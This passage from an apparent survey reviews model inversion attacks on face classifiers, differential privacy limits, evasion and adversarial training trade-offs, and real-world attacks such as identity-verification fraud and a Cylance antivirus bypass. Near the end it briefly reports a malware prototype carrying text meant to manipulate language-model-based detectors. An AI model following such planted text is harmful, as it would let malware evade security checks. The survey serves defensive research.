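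In the third test, deleting 97.8% of the pixels in every FaceScrub photo before training gave little protection against inversion. The resulting ResNet-152 still had a test accuracy of 91.0%, and Plug-and-Play reached an attack accuracy of 59.2% against it. Against the early-stopped model, which was trained on the complete photos and had about the same test accuracy, Plug-and-Play reached 63.4%. IF-GMI reached 86.0% against the ResNet-152 trained on the reduced photos and 88.6% against the early-stopped model.

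However, the researchers had used the complete photos to work out which pixel positions were most useful for telling people apart, and kept those same positions in every photo. About 1,100 of 50,176 pixels remained, as many as in a 33 by 33 pixel thumbnail, and the network could evidently still identify most people from them. The attacker's generator, trained on 70,000 complete faces, could supply the rest. The test shows that a developer cannot judge the risk by how much of each photo the model was trained on, but the model may still have retained much of what makes each face distinctive.

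## Differential privacy against each attack

The evidence for the inversion defences in the last section comes from tests, and better attacks overturned several of the results. Differential privacy, by contrast, provably limits how much any single training record can change the trained model, whatever an attacker knows or tries. How much this helps depends on whether the attack needs one particular record.

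### The definition

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. The second number, δ, allows for rare exceptions. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) set δ to no more than one divided by the number of records in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*.

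With a privacy budget of 1, adding someone's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, since e¹ is about 2.7. If there is a 1% chance that a model trained without Alice's record leads an insurer to reject her, the chance with her record is at most about 2.7%. With a budget of 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the definition no longer rules anything out in this example.

If a hidden attribute has two equally likely values, a privacy budget (ε) of 1 limits an attacker to guessing it correctly 73% of the time, while a budget of 10 allows over 99%. Budgets just under 10 are nevertheless common in deep learning, according to *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025).

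The differential privacy guarantee covers anything computed from the model, so it applies equally to white-box, score and label-only access. It also holds against an attacker who already knows every other training record.

### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, including each training example with probability q.
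2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters as usual.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the clipping threshold is 1, and two examples have gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so it stays as it is. Their sum is (0.9, 0.4). If σ is 1 and the noise happens to be (−0.5, 0.8), the training step uses (0.4, 1.2) instead.

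Clipping ensures that no example can move the sum of the gradients by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Because the noise doesn't grow with the batch, it overwhelms what the model should learn from a batch of two, but the clipped gradients in a batch of thousands can add up to a much larger sum.

Every step uses some of the privacy budget. Hayes and colleagues quote an approximation in which the total used is proportional to q and to the square root of the number of steps, and inversely proportional to σ. Four times as many steps therefore use about twice as much of the budget.

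### Records, people and classes

Most studies count one record as the unit of protection, but one person may have many records. The face models that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked in 2015 were trained on seven photos of each person. The definition applies once per photo, so a privacy budget of 1 per photo becomes 7 per person. Adding or removing all of one person's photos could then change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 1,100.

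The developer needs roughly seven times as much noise to bring the budget back to 1 per person, or can add up each person's gradients and then clip the total. With the second method, the noise stays the same, but seven photos together can contribute no more than one photo could before. The same arithmetic applies to any group, such as a family or all the patients of one clinic.

For face recognition, a strict per-person privacy guarantee conflicts with the purpose of the model. Suppose a model trained without any photos of Alice would label a new photo of her "Alice" one time in 1,000. With a per-person privacy budget (ε) of 1, a model trained with her photos can label it correctly at most 2.7 times in 1,000, ignoring δ. Recognising her 90% of the time requires a budget of at least ln(900), or 6.8.

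A per-photo differential privacy guarantee does not prevent class reconstruction, because the features that a person's photos share remain in the data when any one photo is removed. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) also distinguishes attacks on a class from attacks on a single record. When a label covers thousands of patients, a per-patient privacy budget protects each patient but leaves the pattern they share intact, as intended.

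### Limits on recovering one record

Differential privacy gives its clearest protection against exact reconstruction of a training record. Balle and colleagues studied an attacker who knows all but one of the training records and how the developer trained the model. The attacker trains many imitation models, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one. The attacker then trains another network to reconstruct the missing record from a model's parameters.

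The attack worked on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, provided the attacker knew their random initial parameters. On MNIST, DP-SGD stopped it even with large privacy budgets that barely reduced accuracy.

Balle and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible attack. Let κ be the chance of success for the best guess made without seeing the model. If δ is zero, then

chance of success ≤ κ · e^ε

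Hayes and colleagues give the example of a four-digit number on a car's licence plate, for which κ is 1 in 10,000. A budget of 1 limits the attacker's chance of recovering the number to 0.027%, a budget of 5 to 1.5% and a budget of 8 to 30%. At 10 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. A developer can use a larger budget when the data is harder to guess beforehand.

The formula is often far too pessimistic for DP-SGD. Hayes and colleagues replaced it with a direct comparison between P, the distribution of everything the training run produces when the target record is included, and Q, the same distribution without it:

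chance of success ≤ the largest P(E) among events E with Q(E) ≤ κ

If every batch contains every record, P and Q behave like two overlapping bell curves, as in randomized smoothing. The limit is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ), where T is the number of steps and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. With 100 steps, σ = 10 and ten equally likely candidates for the record (κ = 0.1), the limit is Φ(−1.28 + 1), or about 39%.

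They also built an attack to compare with the limit. The attack uses every noisy gradient to pick the candidate whose own gradient fits best. With a privacy budget of 4 and ten candidates, the limit on the success rate was about 20% when each batch contained 1% of the records, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When batches contained 99% of the records, the limit was 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. The same budget can therefore permit quite different amounts of reconstruction, so a developer worried about it should calculate the risk directly.

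Kulynych and colleagues showed that one such limit applies to both attribute inference and reconstruction. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, with a privacy budget of 10.6, the upper limit on an attacker's improvement over a blind guess is more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis and 52 points under theirs. In a text-classification test, their tighter analysis allowed about 20% less noise at the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

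They also report a limit of under 0.001 percentage points for inferring a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because always answering "no disease" is right 99.99% of the time, so even an attack that identified every patient would raise the success rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

Partial recovery matters too, since a blurred face may still be recognisable. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, therefore set a minimum on the average error of any reconstruction, relative to the best guess made without the model. For a CelebA classifier with a privacy budget of 16, the error in pixel values must be at least 51% of that guess's error. The classifier was 96.1% accurate, one point below an ordinary one. With a budget of 8, the minimum was between 68% and 75% on four image collections. These minimums apply to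 the average error over the population, so some people's photos may be easier to recover. Bourne and Allison leave limits for groups of records to future work.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) objects to the limits' use of κ because it describes the single easiest guess, which may be far more likely to succeed than anything a real attacker would try. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) relaxes the definition of differential privacy to hide only the difference between records within a chosen distance of each other, which takes less noise.

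However, large budgets are a poor choice for small data sets. In *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), even a much weaker attacker could reconstruct examples from small training sets, with as few as ten images in one CIFAR-10 test. Stopping this took so much noise that the models became much less useful.

### Attribute inference and class reconstruction in tests

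In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues also built differentially private dosing models and tested them in simulated clinical trials. Small enough privacy budgets stopped the attack, but they also exposed the simulated patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

Most of the attack's success came from the real link between genes and dose, which a dosing model needs. Noise strong enough to hide that link from an attacker also prevents doctors from using it to choose a dose.

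Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, measured attribute inference over a wide range of privacy budgets. One target was a simple model that sorted images into 100 classes. They scored the attack using Yeom and colleagues' definition of advantage.

When they simply added up the budgets of all the training steps, a total of 10 gave an advantage of 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the model was no better than guessing. At a total of 1,000, the model was about as accurate as one trained without privacy, and the advantage was still only 0.093. The formal guarantee is meaningless at that budget, because the theoretical limit on the advantage, e^ε − 1, already exceeds the maximum possible value of 1 when the budget ε is 1.

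The noise may explain little of the low leakage. Jayaraman and Evans point out that stronger attacks may exist, and that the simple image model leaked almost nothing to a membership inference attacker even when they trained it without noise.

Their budgets also depended on the accounting method. A model with a budget of 10 under a tighter method (Rényi differential privacy) had about the same accuracy and leakage as a model with a budget of 500 under a looser method. Budgets from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

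Differentially private training loses less accuracy than it did in 2019, mainly for developers who can start from a network trained on public data. Hayes and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such a network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 61.9% with a privacy budget of 1, 89.1% with a budget of 10 and 93.9% without differential privacy.

Class reconstruction is harder to prevent with differential privacy. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, who introduced the generator-based attack GMI, concluded that differential privacy in its usual form did little to stop it. The 2026 results in *Robust Privacy* seem more favourable. The label-only attack BREP-MI succeeded for 73% of the people targeted on an ordinary face model and 44% on a DP-SGD model with 97.3% accuracy. Adding more noise cut the attack's success to 17%, but also cut the model's accuracy to 61.7%.

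The privacy budgets in that test ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, so the privacy guarantee explains none of the protection. Clipping and noise changed the model in some way that hindered the attack, and the model, at 61.7% accuracy, had also learned less about each face. The same study found that smoothing the model's answers gave a better trade-off.

### Whether private training helps against evasion

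The definition of differential privacy compares models trained on two different data sets. An evasion attacker changes the input to a finished model, not the training data, so the guarantee does not apply. For example, if a developer chose the two-feature rule 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 without looking at any data, its privacy budget would be zero, but it would be as easy to fool as the same rule learned from data.

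DP-SGD might still make a model more or less robust as a side effect. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) found both effects. Private models were often easier to fool, but with a lot of noise, privacy and robustness no longer seemed to conflict.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, traced much of the apparent robustness to useless gradients. They trained two small network designs on MNIST and attacked them with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. On one design with high noise and a clipping threshold of 10, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success. The other two attacks had no such trouble:

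| Network and training | Boundary Attack success at L2 distance 1 | L2 distance at which Carlini-Wagner always succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Custom design, ordinary training | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| Custom design, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| Custom design, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| Custom design, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| LeNet, ordinary training | 27.5% | 1.21 |
| LeNet, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 1.06 |
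| LeNet, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 0.83 |
| LeNet, σ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2% | 0.63 |

Boenisch and colleagues concluded that private training makes models less robust. Their table supports a narrower reading, that robustness depends on the training settings and not only on the privacy budget. The budget depends on the noise multiplier σ but not on the clipping threshold C, so for each design the two models with σ = 1.3 are equally private. The model with C = 10 was still far easier to fool than the one with C = 1. The noise has standard deviation σC, so raising the threshold made it ten times larger.

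In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) took a network pretrained on public data and retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 2, varying only the clipping threshold and the learning rate. With the settings that gave the best accuracy, the model classified 92.9% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.16% under a PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Settings chosen for robustness gave 89.7% and 68.9%. A non-private model, also tuned for robustness, reached 94.3% and 53.6%.

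Small clipping thresholds with large learning rates worked best. Bu and Zhang's explanation, based on a simple linear model, is that strong clipping gives every example equal influence on the decision boundary. This can shift the boundary in a way that makes the model slightly less accurate but harder to attack.

Their result has limits. When they trained every layer of a network on CelebA photos, with settings not tuned for robustness, accuracy under a 2/255 attack was about 10% at best and usually below 3%, with or without privacy. They also relied on gradient-based attacks, which cannot rule out the masking that Boenisch and colleagues found. Non-private adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 network reached 83.1% accuracy under a 4/255 attack, so DP-SGD is no substitute for a defence designed against evasion.

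Theory has not settled whether differentially private training weakens robustness to evasion. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an error under attack that includes a privacy-noise term that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. This supports the view that private training weakens robustness, at least for the networks the paper covers. The privacy budget does not predict robustness, so each private model needs its own evasion test, including an attack that does not use gradients.

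### PixelDP

Differential privacy can protect against evasion if it is applied to the model's input. PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues published in 2019, treats the pixels of one image as the records in a database. The model adds noise while it makes a prediction, so that no perturbation within a stated distance can raise any label's average score by more than a factor of e^ε, plus δ.

At worst, the winning label's score p_A then falls to (p_A − δ)/e^ε, and the runner-up's score p_B rises to e^ε · p_B + δ. The answer cannot change as long as

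p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and an average score of 0.2 for the runner-up class, the top class needs an average score above 0.57 for the prediction to be certified. Randomized smoothing gives a similar certificate, and its later formula certifies larger distances for the same noise. As Bu and Zhang point out, this certificate does not protect the training records, because the noise hides small changes to the input but does not change each training record's influence.

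## What a defence against one attack does to the other

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion, but it also affects inversion, because it changes the input gradient that both attacks follow.

### Why a robust model may be easier to invert

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of one visible feature with a weight of 1 and 100 faint features with weights of 0.3 each. An inversion attacker who follows the gradient changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the visible feature adds to the score in proportion to 1² = 1, and the faint features together in proportion to 100 × 0.3² = 9. Only a tenth of the rise in score comes from the visible feature. The rest comes from patterns that people cannot see, so the resulting input may score highly without looking like anything recognisable.

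Suppose each faint feature differs by 0.05 between two classes. Together they contribute 100 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5, towards the right answer. An evasion attacker who may change every feature by 0.1 can use them to take away 100 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 3. Adversarial training therefore shrinks their weights. If the weights reach zero, the whole gradient points along the visible feature, and an inversion attacker can raise the score only by making a visible change.

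Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) first reported this side effect in *Robust or Private?*. They trained a VGG16 and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and a second wide ResNet on adversarial examples with changes of up to 10 of the 255 levels. Their simplest inversion attack started from a plain grey image and raised the logit for a chosen class. The ordinary ResNet labelled the image "bird" after 3 steps, and the adversarially trained one after 1,136. But the image from the adversarially trained network showed a recognisable bird, while the one from the ordinary ResNet showed repeated fragments and checked patterns.

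The logits support the explanation. The search reached a "bird" logit of 150 on the ordinary ResNet, where real training images averaged 11. When the researchers gave that network the bird image reconstructed from the robust network, the logit was 21. The ordinary network responded to a visible bird, but the search had found meaningless patterns that scored far higher.

An attack that worked from coarse to fine detail produced better images from the ordinary networks, presumably because the coarse stages filter out faint patterns. It did not improve the images from the robust network, which had fewer such patterns.

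The evidence is mostly pictures. Mejia and colleagues also measured the pixel distance from each reconstruction to the most similar training image, which averaged 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the ordinary ResNet and 132.5 for the VGG16. But they used each network's own features to decide which training image was most similar, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The robust network had also overfitted more, with 99.7% accuracy on its training images and 78.5% on new ones. And each CIFAR-10 class covers thousands of different animals or vehicles, so a clearer reconstruction of a bird does not expose any person's record.

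### Two evaluators, two rankings

Current attacks search with a generator, which already removes much of the noise that defeated pixel searches, so it is less clear that adversarial training still helps the attacker. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2026 by running the Plug-and-Play attack on face models they had trained adversarially at two strengths. On FaceScrub, the L∞ budgets were 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) and 0.031 (about 8 levels).

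As expected, adversarial training raised the alignment score, which is the share of the gradient that lies along the generator's surface. The score was 0.14 for an undefended ResNet-152 and about 0.4 for both adversarially trained ones. Heat maps of the adversarially trained models' gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

However, the adversarially trained models leaked less by the usual measure. The ranking changed when the researchers scored the same images with a second evaluator that they had trained adversarially. The last column shows the average distance to the person's closest training photo, where a smaller distance means a closer likeness.

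| Data set and training | Test accuracy | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | Face distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| FaceScrub, mild adversarial | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| FaceScrub, strong adversarial | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 84.5% | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.852 |
| CelebA, mild adversarial | 81.8% | 41.5% | 71.3% | 0.822 |
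| CelebA, strong adversarial | 74.8% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.887 |

Each evaluator seems to give higher scores to reconstructions from models trained the way it was. An ordinary evaluator relies partly on non-robust features, which an attack can reproduce from an ordinary model but mostly not from a robust one. Fenaux and colleagues saw the same pattern in how adversarial examples transferred between models.

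The robust evaluator's scores may therefore be too high. It recognised 93.3% of real FaceScrub photos, about the same rate at which it matched reconstructions from the mildly trained model to the right person. An attack that maximises confidence may exaggerate the features that robust models rely on.

Face distance supports neither ranking. In both data sets, the mildly trained model gave slightly closer likenesses than the undefended one, and the strongly trained model gave slightly more distant ones. When Smith and colleagues used their adapted attacks on FaceScrub, the undefended model gave the closest likenesses of all, at a face distance of 0.712.

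Adversarial training does not make a face model safe from inversion, since even the lower score for the strongly trained FaceScrub model is 43%. Whether adversarial training increases leakage is still unclear. The lower scores under the standard evaluator may partly reflect the adversarially trained models' lower test accuracy. Torp and colleagues' undefended, early-stopped model had test accuracy and attack accuracy close to those of the model with mild adversarial training. Human judgements, like those Ho and colleagues collected, would be better evidence than either evaluator's scores.

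### What inversion defences do to robustness

Torp and colleagues tested the opposite direction by running AutoAttack on models with inversion defences. With the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was at or near 0% for every model, including the undefended ones, so they used smaller budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The table shows the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub at 0.0025 and 0.0005.

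| Defence | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.0025 | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 12.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 12.1% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 0.6% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The defences that leaked least were also the easiest to fool. But even the largest of these perturbation budgets is only about 0.6 of one pixel level, and an ordinary image file cannot store such a change because it rounds every value to a whole level. At 8/255, even the undefended model had no robustness. The results are better evidence of how much a model relies on faint patterns than of a practical loss of security.

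To quantify the relationship, the researchers fitted a beta regression, which suits outcomes between 0 and 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂A₁ + β₃A₂ + β₄A₃

Here p is the predicted attack accuracy, T is test accuracy, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are robust accuracy at the three budgets, from largest to smallest. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a successful reconstruction. The estimate of β₂ was 12.8. Ten more percentage points of robust accuracy at the largest budget therefore multiply the odds by e^1.28, or 3.6, which would raise an attack accuracy of 50% to 78%.

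The formula fitted the data closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.95 (the maximum is 1) and an average error of about 4 percentage points. However, its five coefficients were estimated from only 18 models, all of them undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, so the estimates are very uncertain. At the middle budget, for instance, lowering attack accuracy by one point is estimated to reduce robust accuracy by anywhere from 2.9 to 58.3 points.

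Torp and colleagues also concluded that test accuracy adds almost nothing to the prediction once robustness is known. This is partly because the smallest budget allows changes of only 1/400 of a level. At that budget, robust accuracy nearly equals test accuracy for most of the models, so the regression can hardly separate the two.

### Predicting leakage for other models

Torp and colleagues did not expect the relationship to hold for defences that disrupt the attacker's search, and it did not hold at first. When Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to 32 models with other defences or training methods, the pseudo-R² dropped to 0.32 and the typical error was 34 percentage points.

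They suspected that weak attacks and the choice of evaluator had hidden the relationship. To test this, they refitted the formula on 16 models of the original four kinds and used it to predict leakage from the other 32:

| How they measured leakage | Pseudo-R² on the 32 models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, standard evaluator | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Adapted attacks, standard evaluator | 0.655 | 21 points |
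| Standard attack, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Adapted attacks, robust evaluator | 0.740 | 16 points |

This is stronger evidence than the original fit, because none of the 32 models influenced the formula. But eight of them are adversarially trained, and the robust evaluator gives especially high scores to reconstructions from such models. The improvement therefore depends partly on whether those scores are right.

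A typical error of 16 points also leaves room for large exceptions. The refitted formula for adapted attacks and the robust evaluator is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.92 + 3.14T + 4.66A₁ + 0.43A₂ − 1.23A₃

It gives these predictions for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub:

| Training | Predicted attack accuracy | Measured attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (used in fitting) | 62% | 76% |
| MIDRE | 61% | 55% |
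| Negative label smoothing | 62% | 48% |
| MixUp (training on blends of two photos) | 57% | 72% |
| Trap-MID | 49% | 66% |
| Strong adversarial training | 98% | 96% |

MIDRE is the most interesting exception. Its test accuracy was 94.1%, against 94.3% for the undefended model, and its robust accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower at any of the three budgets. The formula therefore predicts almost no protection, but measured leakage fell by 21 points. Smith and colleagues ask whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without a matching loss of robustness. MIDRE appears to do so on this network and data set, though on CelebA it lowered test accuracy by about 9 points.

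The coefficients are also unstable. β₄ was 4.4 in the first study and −1.2 in this formula, so neither version gives a reliable estimate of the trade-off between privacy and robustness.

### Training a model to be non-robust

Correlation alone cannot show that non-robust features protect a model. Torp and colleagues therefore designed anti-adversarial training, which makes a model rely on such features deliberately. It minimizes

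L(f(x), y) + λ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y′)

where y′ is a random wrong label and λ sets the strength of the second term. Take a photo of Alice and the wrong label "Bob". The training program first looks for a tiny perturbation that pushes the current model towards "Bob". Adversarial training would then teach the model to keep answering "Alice". Anti-adversarial training teaches it to answer "Bob" for the altered photo and "Alice" for the original. Both photos show the same face, so the model has to learn the difference from the faint pattern.

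The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub and added the second term to half of them, chosen at random. Attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. The version they compared with other defences had a test accuracy of 93.9%, about two points below that of an undefended model. But perturbations of at most 0.00001 per pixel value cut the defended version's accuracy to 11.9%.

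The protection held against the adapted attacks of Smith and colleagues, which reached at most 5.8% accuracy on this network. The robust evaluator recognised even fewer reconstructions. This protection may not require such extreme fragility. A DenseNet-169 trained the same way leaked about as little and still had a robust accuracy of 74.4% at the smallest budget, though this fell to zero at a budget of 0.0005.

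Random assignment shows that the extra term caused the drop in attack accuracy, but it doesn't show how. The model still learns from unaltered photos and may still use visible features. With the extra term, some tiny perturbations of any photo make the model predict other names, so an inversion search may reach high confidence without changing the face much. In that case the model would still contain the information, as it did with negative label smoothing, and a better search could recover it.

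An attack that averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of each image would be a harder test than the adapted attacks, because the averaging might drown out the faint patterns. Torp and colleagues present anti-adversarial training as a defence, but in the later study they call it an experimental tool and not a practical defence.

### Smoothing against a label-only attack

In the *Robust Privacy* experiments, a defence against evasion also reduced inversion, which seems to contradict the trade-off. The researchers applied randomized smoothing to a face model covering 1,000 people from CelebA, taking a majority vote over 100 noisy copies of each query, and then ran the label-only attack BREP-MI against 100 of those people. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

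| Defence | Accuracy | BREP-MI success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| A random wrong label in 5% of answers | 95.4% | 71% |

With σ = 0.1, the attack's success rate fell to 4%. Smoothing also beat DP-SGD at similar accuracy, but only at the privacy budgets mentioned earlier, which are too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

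The accuracy figures are probably too favourable. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 images, one per person, and the undefended model got every one right. In other inversion studies, undefended models trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA identified about 84% to 86% of unseen photos correctly. The 1,000 test images may have been training photos or unusually easy ones, and smoothing may reduce accuracy more on new photos.

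The researchers used the attack's recommended settings, so they did not adapt it to smoothing either. They attribute its failure to smoothing, which they say keeps the answer constant around each query, so the attacker's probes reveal nothing. But Kahla and colleagues designed BREP-MI to widen its search whenever all its probes return the same name, so constant answers around a query alone should only make the attacker search further away.

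The guarantee also covers only a tiny neighbourhood. With σ = 0.05 and 100 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies an L2 distance of only about 0.075 at 99.9% confidence. Spread evenly over a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, that is less than a fifth of a level per colour value. BREP-MI probes with different generator vectors, which can change the face itself.

A certificate does not necessarily hide anything from the attacker, as the two-feature model shows. The model's boundary is a straight line, and noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. With enough noisy copies, the majority vote therefore matches the original label for every input, so the attacker sees the same labels as before. The input (1, 1) gets a certificate of 0.45, which is its distance from the boundary.

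The protection in the face test must therefore come from changes to curved boundaries. Smoothing might, for example, shrink the region of generated faces that the model labels with the target's name. BREP-MI cannot start until it finds one such face. The success rates do not distinguish searches that never started from those that started and failed.

### Smoothing against attribute inference

The same study tested smoothing on 100,000 medical insurance records. The model predicted whether someone was a high-risk patient, and the attacker knew everything in the person's record except age. After seeing the answer "high risk", the attacker searched for the lowest age between 0 and 60 that still produced it. If the answer changed at 36.5, for example, the person had to be between 36.5 and 60, a range of 23.5 years.

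That was also the median range without smoothing. With σ = 0.6 and 5,000 noisy copies, the median range grew to 27.7 years, and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 92.9%. With σ = 1, the range grew to 30.0 years and accuracy fell to 84.2%. The gain is modest for the accuracy lost. A wider range does not necessarily make the attacker's best guess worse, because some ages in it may be much more common than others among people with similar records.

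### How both results could be true

Unlike adversarial training, smoothing can change a service's answers without retraining the model, and *Robust Privacy* uses it this way. BREP-MI relies on how the labels change around a particular face, which smoothing may disturb. An attacker who has the model's parameters can leave out the noise and attack the original model, whose gradients are as useful as before. If the developer also trains the model to cope with noise, its gradients may follow visible structure more closely, which would help that attacker.

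Even a label-only attacker may be able to get around smoothing by using LOKT, the attack that inverts a surrogate instead of the target model. The surrogate learns from labels across the whole range of faces, so the attacker need not follow the boundary near one of them. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, train it in two steps:

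1. Train a generator that takes a name and a random vector, and ask the target model to label the faces it produces.
2. Train a surrogate on those faces and labels, while the generator learns to produce faces that the surrogate assigns to the requested name.

The attacker never sees the target model's confidence scores, but Nguyen and colleagues found that faces given high confidence by the surrogate usually had high confidence under the target model too. They attribute this to networks learning common, simple patterns first. LOKT beat BREP-MI by more than 15 percentage points on every benchmark they used.

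A related test in *Robust Privacy* suggests that smoothing would do little to stop this. The researchers trained a copy of a smoothed CIFAR-10 model from its labels, and the copy's accuracy fell along with the smoothed model's. They concluded that smoothing is not designed to prevent such copying.

This reconciliation is an inference from experiments that used different models, attacks and evaluators. To test it directly, researchers could train one face model normally and another adversarially, then attack each with and without smoothing, using an adapted BREP-MI, LOKT and a white-box attack. If the explanation is right, smoothing will hinder BREP-MI much more than the other two attacks. Adversarial training should also make the white-box reconstructions easier for people to recognise, whichever evaluator the researchers use.

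## Attacks on systems in use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers attacked models they had trained or downloaded themselves. There is less evidence about attacks on systems in use. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques from a US non-profit research organisation, grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, meaning roughly that it has worked in research, in a test on a realistic system, or in a real attack. Criminals use evasion, but seldom with the methods researchers study. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, grades model inversion as only "feasible".

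### Evasion by criminals

ID.me is a US company that verifies people's identities online, partly by checking their faces. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 it detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several states used to screen unemployment claims. People wore masks, or showed the camera a deepfake or someone else's photo or video. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded, and it comes from a company that sells fraud prevention. Estimates of national losses from unemployment fraud by its chief executive, Blake Hall, grew from $100 billion to $400 billion within months, according to Vice's *Facial recognition failures are locking people out of unemployment systems*. Hall disputed the lowest figure and said the estimates rose as ID.me screened more claimants.

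US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had got fake driver's licences past ID.me by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification* describes what appears to be the same case, with at least 180 false claims in California and at least $3.4 million paid out. The man had obtained the licences using stolen personal details. If the licences showed him in the same wigs, the face comparison correctly found a match and the document check failed.

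The second well-documented case involves phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to collect passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined a commercial detector that combines several models and sends doubtful pages to human analysts. Among 4,600 doubtful pages, the study found 100 that attackers had altered to avoid detection. The attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did not use optimization.

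This sample would miss any page that an attacker had optimised well enough for the detector to pass it confidently, because such a page would never have reached the analysts. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common but does not rule out sophisticated ones.

The record for 2025 and 2026 is sparse. In 2025, the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing text meant to manipulate detectors based on language models. The text did not work on the models Check Point tried, according to PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*. Planting instructions for a language model to follow is a different technique from the evasion attacks described earlier, though the goal here was the same.

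Sophos, another security company, describes an attacker who repeatedly tested and revised malware against products that monitor computers for intrusions. AI tools helped organise the work, but a person still reviewed the results. This resembles a label-only attack in which the attacker tests on their own machine, where query monitoring cannot detect the tests. It is unclear whether the attacker had to evade machine-learning models, since such products also use fixed rules.

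### Demonstrations on security products

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. They found that the product was biased towards a particular video game. Adding certain text to the end of a malicious file made it look harmless to the product without changing how the program ran.

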